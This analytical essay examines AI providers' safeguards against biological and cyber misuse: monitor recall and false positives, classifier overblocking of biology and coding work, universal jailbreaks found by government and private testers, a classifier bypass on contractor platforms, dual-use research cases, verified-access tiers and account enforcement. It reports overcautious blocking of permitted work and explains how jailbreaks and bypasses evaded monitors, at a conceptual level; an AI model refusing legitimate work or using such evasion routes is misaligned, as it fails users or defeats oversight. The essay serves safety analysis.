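OpenAI publishes estimates of recall, the share of dangerous cases that a monitor flags, which red-teaming does not provide. On its test set for GPT-5.6, OpenAI found that the monitor flagged 94.8 per cent of dangerous cases in biology and 80.6 per cent in cybersecurity. The company deliberately chose hard cases: borderline conversations from real traffic, conversations that its investigators particularly wanted the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour it had not yet seen. Recall is therefore probably higher on blunt requests for a weapon, though it is probably lower against someone who keeps adjusting a request until it passes.

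OpenAI also gives separate figures for prompts and answers. In biology, the monitor caught 87.7 per cent of cases from the prompt and 89.7 per cent from the answer. Suppose a case counts as caught if either check flags it. If the two checks made unrelated mistakes, both would miss only 1.3 per cent of cases (0.123 × 0.103). The monitor actually missed 5.2 per cent, four times as many. In cybersecurity, the same calculation gives 5.1 per cent, but the monitor missed 19.4 per cent. A case that gets past one check is evidently much more likely than average to get past the other.

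Recall means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold, because a monitor that flagged everything would have perfect recall. OpenAI does not publish that rate for GPT-5.6, but it reports that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those on earlier models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an outside test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which gave the model harmful and harmless biological requests with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it missed about half as many. It also wrongly refused more of the harmless requests, 4.7 per cent compared with 1 per cent for Sol.

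Sol's results also show how much such figures depend on the examples tested. In OpenAI's own test, recall in biology was 94.8 per cent, yet Sol with its safeguards on refused only two thirds of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. The two organisations may disagree about which requests are dangerous, and SecureBio noted that the answers Sol did give varied in risk, so neither figure can be taken as the share of bioterrorists that OpenAI would catch.

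Anthropic describes the same trade-off in the hacking safeguards on Claude Fable 5. The classifiers block a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models and accepted more false positives.

Astra also refuses far more jailbreaks before any monitor intervenes. On a fixed set of high-risk biological jailbreaks, it refused 97.3 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8 per cent. The comparison exaggerates the progress, because OpenAI had used attacker models to write prompts that would beat its earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra's result does not come only from memorising the habits of attackers seen in training. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the family, refused 73.8 per cent. Attackers can choose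 which model to ask, so a company's protection is limited by its least protected model that is capable enough to help them.

### Government testers and universal jailbreaks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 leading AI systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It tested the safeguards on GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the system in response. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks, such as finding security flaws and writing code to exploit them. The jailbreaks did not appear to reduce the model's skill on public hacking tests. Providers therefore cannot rely on jailbreaks making the model less accurate, as some disguises did in tests by Cunningham and colleagues.

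AISI could read the safety monitor's reasoning, knew the exact wording of the policy, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. This information, which a criminal would lack, must have made jailbreaks easier to find, but the tests don't show how long an outsider would need. OpenAI worked to reproduce and counter the jailbreaks that AISI had reported before the launch, but AISI expects further testing to turn up similar ones. Its finding concerns hacking, where the monitor's recall is also lower, and is not evidence that the biological safeguards are equally weak.

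OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using over 700,000 hours of graphics processor time, and tested the best one on a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model succeeded at 83.0 per cent of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6 per cent it achieved without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded at 10.0 per cent. After further repairs it succeeded at none, though that result applies only to this jailbreak. A task could involve hundreds of steps with software tools, which presumably gave the monitor many chances to interrupt.

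Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak for Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, which required both broader access to forbidden help and little loss of the model's skill. OpenAI's own testers found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added countermeasures. Its testers may have succeeded where the firms did not because they could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies.

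Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a similar case, in which government testers developed a universal jailbreak against the company's safeguards. Anthropic restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of weakness rather than patching the one attack. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), infers from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources, and doubts that AISI is anywhere near the limit of what is possible.

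All this suggests the bounty results are a lower bound on what skilled attackers can do. Very few people who want to commit mass murder will have AISI's expertise, let alone its access, but they would need neither if someone else published or sold a jailbreak.

### Half a million false flags

The earlier example of false positives assumed a hundred dangerous requests in a million. If a service instead handled a billion messages and only ten were dangerous, a monitor with the 94.8 per cent recall from OpenAI's biology test and the 0.05 per cent false-positive rate from Anthropic's trial would flag nine or ten dangerous messages and about 500,000 harmless ones. The two rates come from different systems, so this is only an illustration.

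In general, the share of flags that are correct is

r·d / (r·d + f·(1 − d))

where r is the recall, f is the false-positive rate and d is the share of messages that are dangerous. Here d is one in a hundred million, and about one flag in 53,000 is correct. Perfect recall would barely improve this, since it would add only half a dangerous message on average. Halving the false-positive rate would double the share of correct flags.

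A flag needs a second look before anyone acts on it. If staff spent five minutes on each, 500,000 flags would take about 42,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for twenty people. If a stronger model checked the flags first, discarding 999 in every 1,000 false ones and keeping nine in ten true ones, staff would receive about 500 false flags and eight or nine true ones, which one person could read in a week. Recall would fall from 94.8 to about 85 per cent.

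How accurate a flag has to be depends on what the provider does with it. Withholding an answer from one message in two thousand is a tolerable nuisance, but it would be absurd to close half a million accounts, or report half a million people to the police, to reach ten dangerous people.

The figure of ten dangerous messages in a billion is invented, and nobody knows the real one. If 10,000 of the billion messages were dangerous, about one flag in 54 would be correct. That would still be too few for a provider to act on flags alone, but staff would need much less help from a second model.

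### Attackers who need several answers

Greenblatt's argument about repeated requests looks even stronger with OpenAI's recall figures. If the monitor misses 5.2 per cent of dangerous requests and an attacker needs five answers, the chance that it misses all five is 0.052⁵, or about four in ten million. At the 19.4 per cent miss rate of OpenAI's monitor in cybersecurity, the chance is about three in ten thousand.

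This protection depends on how many answers the attacker needs. OpenAI worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of defence, because it expects an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with many steps. Mowshowitz thinks a group might be held up by only one or a few bottlenecks, in which case a single exchange could help it substantially. For such a group, the chance of escaping is 5.2 per cent with one request and 0.27 per cent with two. Both views may be right about different people. A novice who has to learn everything would need many answers, while a trained biologist who lacks one technique might need only one.

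Like Greenblatt's calculation, this one assumes independent misses, and OpenAI's separate figures for prompts and answers already suggest otherwise within a single conversation. A universal jailbreak breaks the assumption almost completely. Let u be the chance that an attacker has a working universal jailbreak, m the share of ordinary dangerous requests that the monitor misses, and k the number of answers needed. The chance of escaping detection is then

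u + (1 − u)·mᵏ

If one attacker in a hundred has such a jailbreak, the chance is about 1 per cent, some 26,000 times higher than four in ten million. Raising the monitor's recall on ordinary requests from 94.8 to 99 per cent would not noticeably change this result. The risk from an attacker who needs several answers therefore depends mostly on how hard a universal jailbreak is to obtain and how quickly the provider closes it. This is a good reason for companies to devote so much of their testing to universal jailbreaks, even though a narrower one might be enough for an attacker with a single bottleneck.

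Searching for a jailbreak can also expose the person doing it. Bounty hunters made 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's newest system to find one high-risk vulnerability. An attacker who made even a small fraction of those attempts from one account would trigger the classifiers repeatedly, and Anthropic says it could investigate such users. Someone who gets a finished jailbreak from another person doesn't leave this record of repeated attempts.

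### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Jailbreaks differ greatly in how much harm they make possible, and companies count them differently. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether an attack produced answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's. OpenAI asked its testers whether an attack unlocked forbidden behaviour and preserved the model's skill. So when both report that testers found no qualifying jailbreak, they mean somewhat different things.

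Anthropic has drafted a common scale for hacking, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level comes from the sum of scores on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different targets or offensive tasks the same technique works on.
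- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0 overall. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw at that time would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today, even if the model behaved identically, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell and attackers would gain nothing from the model's help.

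Assessors can raise the final level but never lower it. They might raise it when a jailbreak can't be fixed quickly, or when a single output is dangerous enough to need a response.

This discretion would matter a great deal if anyone extended the scale to biological weapons. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero for discoverability. That is reasonable for ordinary crime, where the harm grows with the number of criminals who have the technique. But in Bostrom's worst cases, one group with one jailbreak is enough, and it would have every reason to keep the jailbreak secret. Simply adding the four scores would therefore underrate the kind of jailbreak that a checkpoint against mass murder most needs to stop.

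### Eleven months without classifiers

Recall and red-teaming figures measure how classifiers perform when they are running. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic explained how 133 million contractor conversations came to run without its biological classifiers. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they averaged about 2,700 exchanges each. That is about as many questions as Greenblatt thought a would-be bioterrorist might need to ask, although Anthropic found that most of the conversations were short.

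The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so nothing the classifiers would have caught reached a reviewer. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

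After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might be dual-use but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk.

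The review is reassuring about flagrant misuse but less so about a careful attacker. At the 0.05 per cent rate of Anthropic's live trial, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,000 flags. The comparison is rough, because one transcript can contain many exchanges, but the review seems to have been much less ready to flag misuse than the classifiers it stood in for. Its sampling is a bigger weakness. A red-teaming job would have been ideal cover for an attacker, but staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged transcripts from red-teaming. If one of the 378 had been malicious, the chance that staff read it was about 8 per cent.

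Anthropic also corrected its February 2026 report, which had rated the risk from its models as very low without considering the contractor platforms. It now says the risk at that time was low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on ai.rud.is, notes that this change concerns known chemical and biological weapons and followed the disclosure of the gap. Mowshowitz finds the current rating of biological risk, low but not negligible, reasonable for now.

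The gap is as much a failure of premise 2 (inspection) as of premise 3 (recognition), since the traffic passed through Anthropic's computers and no classifier examined it. Average recall can understate how serious such a gap is. If 1 per cent of a service's traffic bypasses a monitor with 94.8 per cent recall, recall over all the traffic falls only to 93.9 per cent, but it falls to zero for an attacker who finds the bypass. Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

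Another one had come to light on the same platforms in April 2026, when Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used it to run models outside their assigned work. The key worked for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological classifiers to block its answers. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the information came from a tip from outside the company.

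## Dual-use research and access for verified users

A monitor might judge a request's topic, the help requested and the user's purpose. Suppose two people ask a model, in identical words, why the virus they are growing keeps dying. One is developing a live vaccine, and the other wants to start an epidemic. Both requests concern virology and call for the same laboratory advice, and the monitor cannot tell from the text which user intends harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives live vaccines as an example of this difficulty, because making one requires scientists to grow the pathogen it protects against.

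Published monitors, such as OpenAI's two-tier system, mostly assess the topic of a conversation and the help the model gives. A monitor can infer a user's purpose only from what the user discloses or from clues in their behaviour.

Better reading would not solve the problem. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence,

odds of a harmful purpose after reading = odds before reading × P(text | harmful purpose) / P(text | honest purpose)

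The fraction is the probability that an attacker would write this text divided by the probability that an honest user would. Suppose one in 100,000 people who ask about growing the virus is an attacker, and attackers phrase the question just as vaccine developers do. The fraction is then 1, and the odds that the user is an attacker stay at about one in 100,000 no matter how good the monitor is. If someone mentions wanting to kill people, the fraction is enormous, but Anthropic regards open malice as a sign that the person is probably not very sophisticated.

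Users sometimes do not know the purpose of their own work. Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Ken Alibek, who became its first deputy director before defecting to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned the real aim only after promotion to an inner circle. If one of the other scientists had asked an AI model for help, a monitor that knew the scientist's intentions perfectly would still have found them harmless.

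### Four research projects that used Claude

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes real projects of this ambiguous kind. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents. It says the people involved are working scientists and does not allege that they intended harm.

In May 2026 the company found that a researcher outside the US was using Claude to plan work on highly pathogenic bird flu. The project studied how the virus adapts to mammals and how it causes severe disease beyond the respiratory tract. Such work could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help somebody create a dangerous strain or lead to a laboratory accident. Over several weeks the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about study design, data analysis and writing.

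All these exchanges took place on two of Anthropic's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and, after the company retired it, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic attributes this to its classifiers, which block its stronger models from helping to construct more dangerous pandemic pathogens. It estimates that the weak models gave mainly clerical help, so the classifiers made the help worse but did not stop the project. The researcher's data also suggested that the group probably had samples of the virus, which no model could have supplied.

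Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, drafted an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, and the request was not blocked. The model took about an hour to write the application, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The application described a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities and proposed to study genes that help these viruses evade the immune system. The applicant was a customer of a reseller that served more than a dozen unrelated people through one account.

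The classifier did not block this work because it was dual-use and its explicit aim was to weaken the virus. But knowing which gene helps a virus evade immunity is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen that ability. Researchers can also choose how to describe their work. In a separate case involving a reseller platform, a team studying chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, had a grant request blocked. Its later research documents emphasised the functions that the altered virus lost.

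The other two projects concerned toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom peptides (small protein-like molecules) from several groups of animals, and then a program to generate optimised versions of them. The stated goal was to develop new painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. This is plausible, since scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. But the atlas also contained starting points for paralysing molecules, derived from toxins that are export-controlled because they could serve as incapacitating agents.

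The second toxin researcher redesigned a range of toxins by computer for a national research programme, again with largely medical aims. The work included part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a haemorrhagic-fever virus. Claude helped write the quarterly progress reports, and the researcher told it to keep the descriptions of these agents vague. This request is more suspicious than anything in the account of the venom atlas, though a scientist might also be vague to protect unpublished results.

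The classifier barely interfered with either toxin project. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these were specialists working on new compounds. Letting both projects through would probably not lower the classifier's measured recall, because a company measures recall against the categories the classifier is meant to detect. A classifier can therefore have high recall and still let through a great deal of work that could do harm.

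Anthropic banned both toxin researchers in May 2026 for using Claude from a region it does not serve. Anthropic can enforce that rule without deciding what the research was for, and someone doing the same work in a supported country would not have broken the rule.

Anthropic concludes from these cases that a classifier cannot allow the benefits of advanced dual-use research while preventing the harm, because it cannot reliably identify intent. The company thinks the only safe way to offer the strongest biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

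### Blocking the whole subject

A provider that cannot tell why a user is asking can still prevent misuse by blocking everything that might be dangerous. Anthropic did roughly this with Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked. When the classifier flags a question, the system passes it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Because honest users still get an answer, Anthropic can block more questions.

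pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would redirect questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Anthropic conceded at the release that its safeguards were stricter than ideal, but argued that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone.

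In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology questions passed to Opus 5 by about 85 per cent. The change mostly helps doctors and people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic accepts that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research.

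Programmers have had similar trouble. When Anthropic introduced a new hacking classifier for Fable 5, it admitted that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session with the next version, Fable 5.1. Part of that reduction came from a policy change allowing the model to search for software vulnerabilities, so the figure does not measure accuracy alone. The model still does not handle requests to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) or carry out penetration tests (attacks on a system to find its weaknesses).

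The safeguards also affected work that was not obviously about security or biology. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on computer use and business workflows, the safeguards intervened on some tasks, and the model scored zero on those. Anthropic does not say how many tasks were affected. The reductions of 85 and 60 per cent are hard to interpret without knowing how often the safeguards intervened before.

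OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that the safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended.

The harm a missed attack could do is a strong reason to block advice that is useful mainly for weapons. It is a weaker reason to block a whole field such as virology, because slowing medical research can also lead to deaths. The harm from blocking depends on how much worse the fallback model is. A biologist who has to use Opus 5 still has a capable model. The gap between it and the strongest models is probably small for some tasks, but it will grow if the strongest models keep improving and the fallback does not.

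### Who gets verified and what they can do

Trusted access gives vetted users help that a provider blocks for everyone else. In Bayes' rule, vetting changes the prior odds, which are the odds that a user is an attacker before the monitor reads their messages. Suppose again that one potential user in 100,000 is an attacker, and that the checks admit 80 per cent of honest applicants but only 5 per cent of attackers. Among the people admitted, the odds fall sixteenfold, to about one in 1.6 million. These figures are invented, and no provider can reliably measure the share of attackers it admits, since an attacker who passes the checks looks like any other customer.

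Anthropic has published the most detailed rules for cybersecurity. Its generally available models can review code and patch known flaws, but they block most other security work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). A security professional who needs more can apply for one of three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Approved users | Target for a decision |
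|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual applicant must first verify their identity with a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, collects and stores both for Anthropic. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number.

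Applicants then describe their security work, and those who want Red Team Access must also provide evidence for it. A small testing firm, for example, needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent client reference or similar document. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access.

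Organisations must also attest that they protect their accounts, since anyone who stole a verified customer's access could use the unlocked model without any checks. Even the lowest tier requires organisations to use a second proof of identity at login and replace access keys at least every seven days. The higher tiers also require background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

Some safeguards remain after approval. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage and any request made with stated malicious intent in every tier. It normally stores participants' conversations to look for misuse. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the arrangement as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for models without their filters.

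The surveillance has exceptions. Some organisations can use the programme internally under zero data retention, which means the provider does not store prompts and answers after processing them. Anthropic is also introducing a system that stores the data in a cloud the customer controls. Anthropic says this system can still detect misuse, but that by default the customer's own staff will carry out any human review.

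A verified customer could in principle give unverified people access to the unlocked model. To prevent this, Anthropic requires separate approval for each service that a customer sells using the model. A security firm's staff can use Claude on a client's behalf, but the firm cannot yet sell a product that lets clients write their own prompts.

For biology, Anthropic offers one model in two versions, Fable 5.1 with the public safeguards and Mythos 5.1 with more permissive ones for vetted users. Life scientists get safeguards that allow professional research and development, and all other safeguards stay in place. At launch in September 2026, Mythos 5.1 was open only to a set of US organisations, though Anthropic was working with the government to expand access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the newer version as also available only to vetted organisations.

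OpenAI's biology programme also admits only organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply for their organisation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. An approved organisation may then use OpenAI's main models for the activities in its application, such as vaccine development or public-health work. OpenAI can demand more documents later or withdraw access without a refund.

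A separate programme covers GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) sets three conditions: legitimate research with a clear public benefit, adequate controls against misuse, and access only for approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI first offered the model to qualified US businesses in April 2026 and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September.

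OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of testers and then to defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. The difference between public and trusted access can be large. OpenAI tested Astra on 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web programs, and found that it took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was tested with Daybreak Blue access, and OpenAI cautions that the results do not describe the default version.

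### An insider, a state laboratory and an independent scientist

An insider at a genuine research institute can pass every identity and affiliation check. OpenAI therefore makes the institute partly responsible for watching its own staff. Customers of its biology programme agree to have channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, and background checks where appropriate. They also name someone to oversee the programme, and must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse. These measures work only if a colleague notices something. They also rest largely on the customer's own assurances, and a small laboratory may have nobody independent enough to watch the person in charge.

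A larger programme is more likely to include an attacker. At the invented rate of one attacker in 1.6 million verified users, a programme with 16,000 users would have about a 1 per cent chance of including one, and a programme with 160,000 users about a 10 per cent chance. Providers can keep the risk low by limiting the programme's size, but this excludes most honest researchers.

The number of attackers who pass verification also understates the danger they pose. The checks favour people with training, colleagues and a laboratory, who can act on a model's advice more easily than the novices the checks exclude, and who may need only one answer. Having to identify themselves should deter ordinary criminals, but not what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. Providers therefore still need to monitor verified users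 for dangerous patterns over time, and should be wary of leaving human review entirely to the customer.

A state laboratory is a harder case, because it may be a real institution with a harmful purpose. Anthropic cites the US intelligence community's assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Biopreparat could have supplied real scientists, most of whom would sincerely have described their work as defensive. In Anthropic's own cases, the bird flu researcher's institution seemed credible, and both toxin projects had state support. Checking that these institutions existed would not have shown whether to trust them.

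In practice the providers rely heavily on a laboratory's country when deciding access. Anthropic does not serve some regions and developed its biology programme with the US government. OpenAI works with Los Alamos, a US national laboratory, on protein design. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that selected government partners can also use GPT-Rosalind to prepare for pandemics. Relying on country may be sensible when a provider cannot inspect a foreign laboratory, but it means judging the government with little regard to the particular project. It also excludes a lot of harmless research. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

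Independent scientists have the opposite problem, an honest purpose but no institution to vouch for it. In cybersecurity, Anthropic lets freelance researchers and bug bounty hunters with a passport apply for Defense Access, but the more powerful tiers remain closed to individuals. OpenAI's biology programme is not open to people without an organisation. Anthropic's free and discounted subscriptions for scientists require a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit institution. Any researcher can apply for Anthropic's research credits, but the company said in August 2026 that people working in biology and chemistry would still be limited to its Opus-class models.

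The risk of accidents is another reason for this caution, besides the fear of attackers. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published by the research organisation GovAI, warns that AI may increase the number of hobbyists, new entrants and poorly funded laboratories that work with dangerous materials outside the usual safety rules. Their intentions are benign or ambiguous, but they may cause accidents. A passport check does not reduce that risk, whereas a university or company can supervise experiments and enforce safety rules.

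Reviewing the project itself could help some of the people whom institutional checks exclude. When Anthropic invited applications for rare disease research grants, it said that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. A reviewer could examine the planned experiments, ask who would supervise them, and unlock only the help the experiments require. But every application would take an expert's time, and the reviewer would still have to rely on the applicant's account of the work's purpose.

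## Following accounts: review, bans and reports to the authorities

A provider can often learn a good deal about a user's purpose from a month of requests from the same account, even if a single request reveals nothing. Following accounts also gives the provider a person to act against, which premise 4 (stopping the attacker in time) requires.

Bayes' rule shows how much an account's history can help identify an attacker. Suppose again that one in 100,000 people who ask about growing a certain virus is an attacker, and that an attacker is three times as likely as an honest user to send each of the account's requests. If a system judges each request separately, the odds stay at about 3 in 100,000, too low to justify any action. Ten such requests judged together multiply the original odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which raises the probability that the user is an attacker to about 37 per cent.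 This overstates the gain, because it treats the requests as independent evidence, and an honest project also produces many similar questions.

### From a flagged message to a banned account

According to its safety document for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reviews accounts as well as individual messages. If an account reaches a set level of risk in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, OpenAI may run a deeper automated review, and in some cases staff then examine the account. They can act against openly malicious use, and also against dual-use work that shows signs of bad intent or a pattern of escalation. Such a pattern might consist of repeated attempts to chain exploits together, or repeated requests for practical help in biology that OpenAI's policy forbids.

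The response depends on how worried the reviewers are. OpenAI can monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or withdraw the strongest biological or hacking capabilities. It suspends or bans accounts in cases of higher concern. The intermediate steps are useful because someone with a 37 per cent chance of being an attacker is far too risky to ignore but still more likely to be innocent. OpenAI concedes that account-level enforcement is coarse when applied to dual-use work and that its automated systems may flag some valuable defensive research.

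Anthropic has a team that investigates serious cases. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the team's leads come from the company's detection tools and enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. The investigators work out what the user did and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. Anthropic then bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its classifiers, and shares them with governments, partners and the public when relevant. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists this work separately from offline monitoring of past traffic.

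Investigators who want to remove a person, and not just one account, have to find the person's other accounts. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes a group of Russian freelancers who used Claude to write software for attack drones. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group, but eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work, so a monitor that read their messages would have found nothing wrong. Investigators often link accounts through technical records instead. In the case of the reseller whose customer wrote the orthopoxvirus grant application, Anthropic traced logins to proxies (relay computers that hide a user's location). The reseller shared these proxies with a farm of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. This kind of evidence can mislead investigators because honest people also use proxies. When Anthropic says it disrupted an operation, it means that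 it banned every account it could link to the actor, but it cannot count the accounts it failed to link.

Most enforcement is far more routine. On its transparency page, Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, about 63,000 a day. Staff can have investigated only a small fraction of these. The total covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions, and Anthropic does not report weapons-related bans separately.

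About 398,000 banned users appealed and 42,000 won, or 10.6 per cent. In the previous half-year, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and granted 1,700, or 3.3 per cent. The higher success rate could mean that more bans were mistaken, or that reviewers became more generous. Successful appeals amount to 0.4 per cent of all bans, which is a minimum for the share of mistakes because many people who lose an account unfairly will open another or go elsewhere instead of appealing.

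### Clio and the methods that followed it

Anthropic introduced Clio in December 2024 to learn how people used Claude without having staff read individual chats. A language model summarised what the user wanted in each conversation. Clio then grouped similar summaries, and a model instructed to leave out private details gave each group a title and description. Clio arranged the groups into a hierarchy, so an analyst could start with a broad subject such as programming and move down to narrower tasks. It also dropped any group with too few accounts to protect privacy.

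In September 2024, Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but the prompts had a similar structure across many accounts. Anthropic also used Clio to find unauthorised resale of Claude.

The privacy rule is a serious limitation for a checkpoint against mass murder, because Clio can find rare behaviour only if enough accounts share it. A lone attacker with an unusual project would either be grouped with many ordinary biologists or form a group too small for Clio to show.

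In early 2025 Anthropic published a second method, hierarchical summarisation, which summarises each interaction and then summarises those summaries together. It can reveal harm that appears only in aggregate, such as one user having a model click on thousands of advertisements. Anthropic's investigators used both methods that year. By 2026 the company had decided that it also needed to keep business customers' conversations with its strongest models for a time, so that automated systems could compare them across sessions and accounts.

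### When the provider keeps no record

Many business customers had zero data retention contracts, under which a provider's classifiers can read each exchange as it passes but cannot compare it with earlier ones. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question is ordinary for a security team, but together they might be preparation for an attack.

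When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. In its August risk report, quoted by Axios, the company predicted that the rule would be unpopular and might harm its business, especially if competitors did not do the same, but called it essential for detecting "sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". The rule was unpopular, and many businesses declined to use the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on puzzles they have not seen, would not run its verified tests of Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

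OpenAI took the other side of this dispute in August. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it promises to keep offering zero data retention and previews a system called Private Safety Processing. Conversations stay on the customer's infrastructure, or are stored on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. If they find one, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity but not what anyone wrote. OpenAI can use that information to decide on enforcement, and the customer can share the conversation to appeal or help an investigation.

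Under zero retention, OpenAI may have to decide whether to ban a customer without reading the customer's conversations. Work on a weapon or a vaccine could trigger an automated flag for "biology, severe", and the previous sections showed how often monitors get that distinction wrong. A customer with a good explanation has every reason to share the conversation, but so does one who can give a plausible explanation for something worse. OpenAI also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention, so it could withdraw the option if the system proves inadequate.

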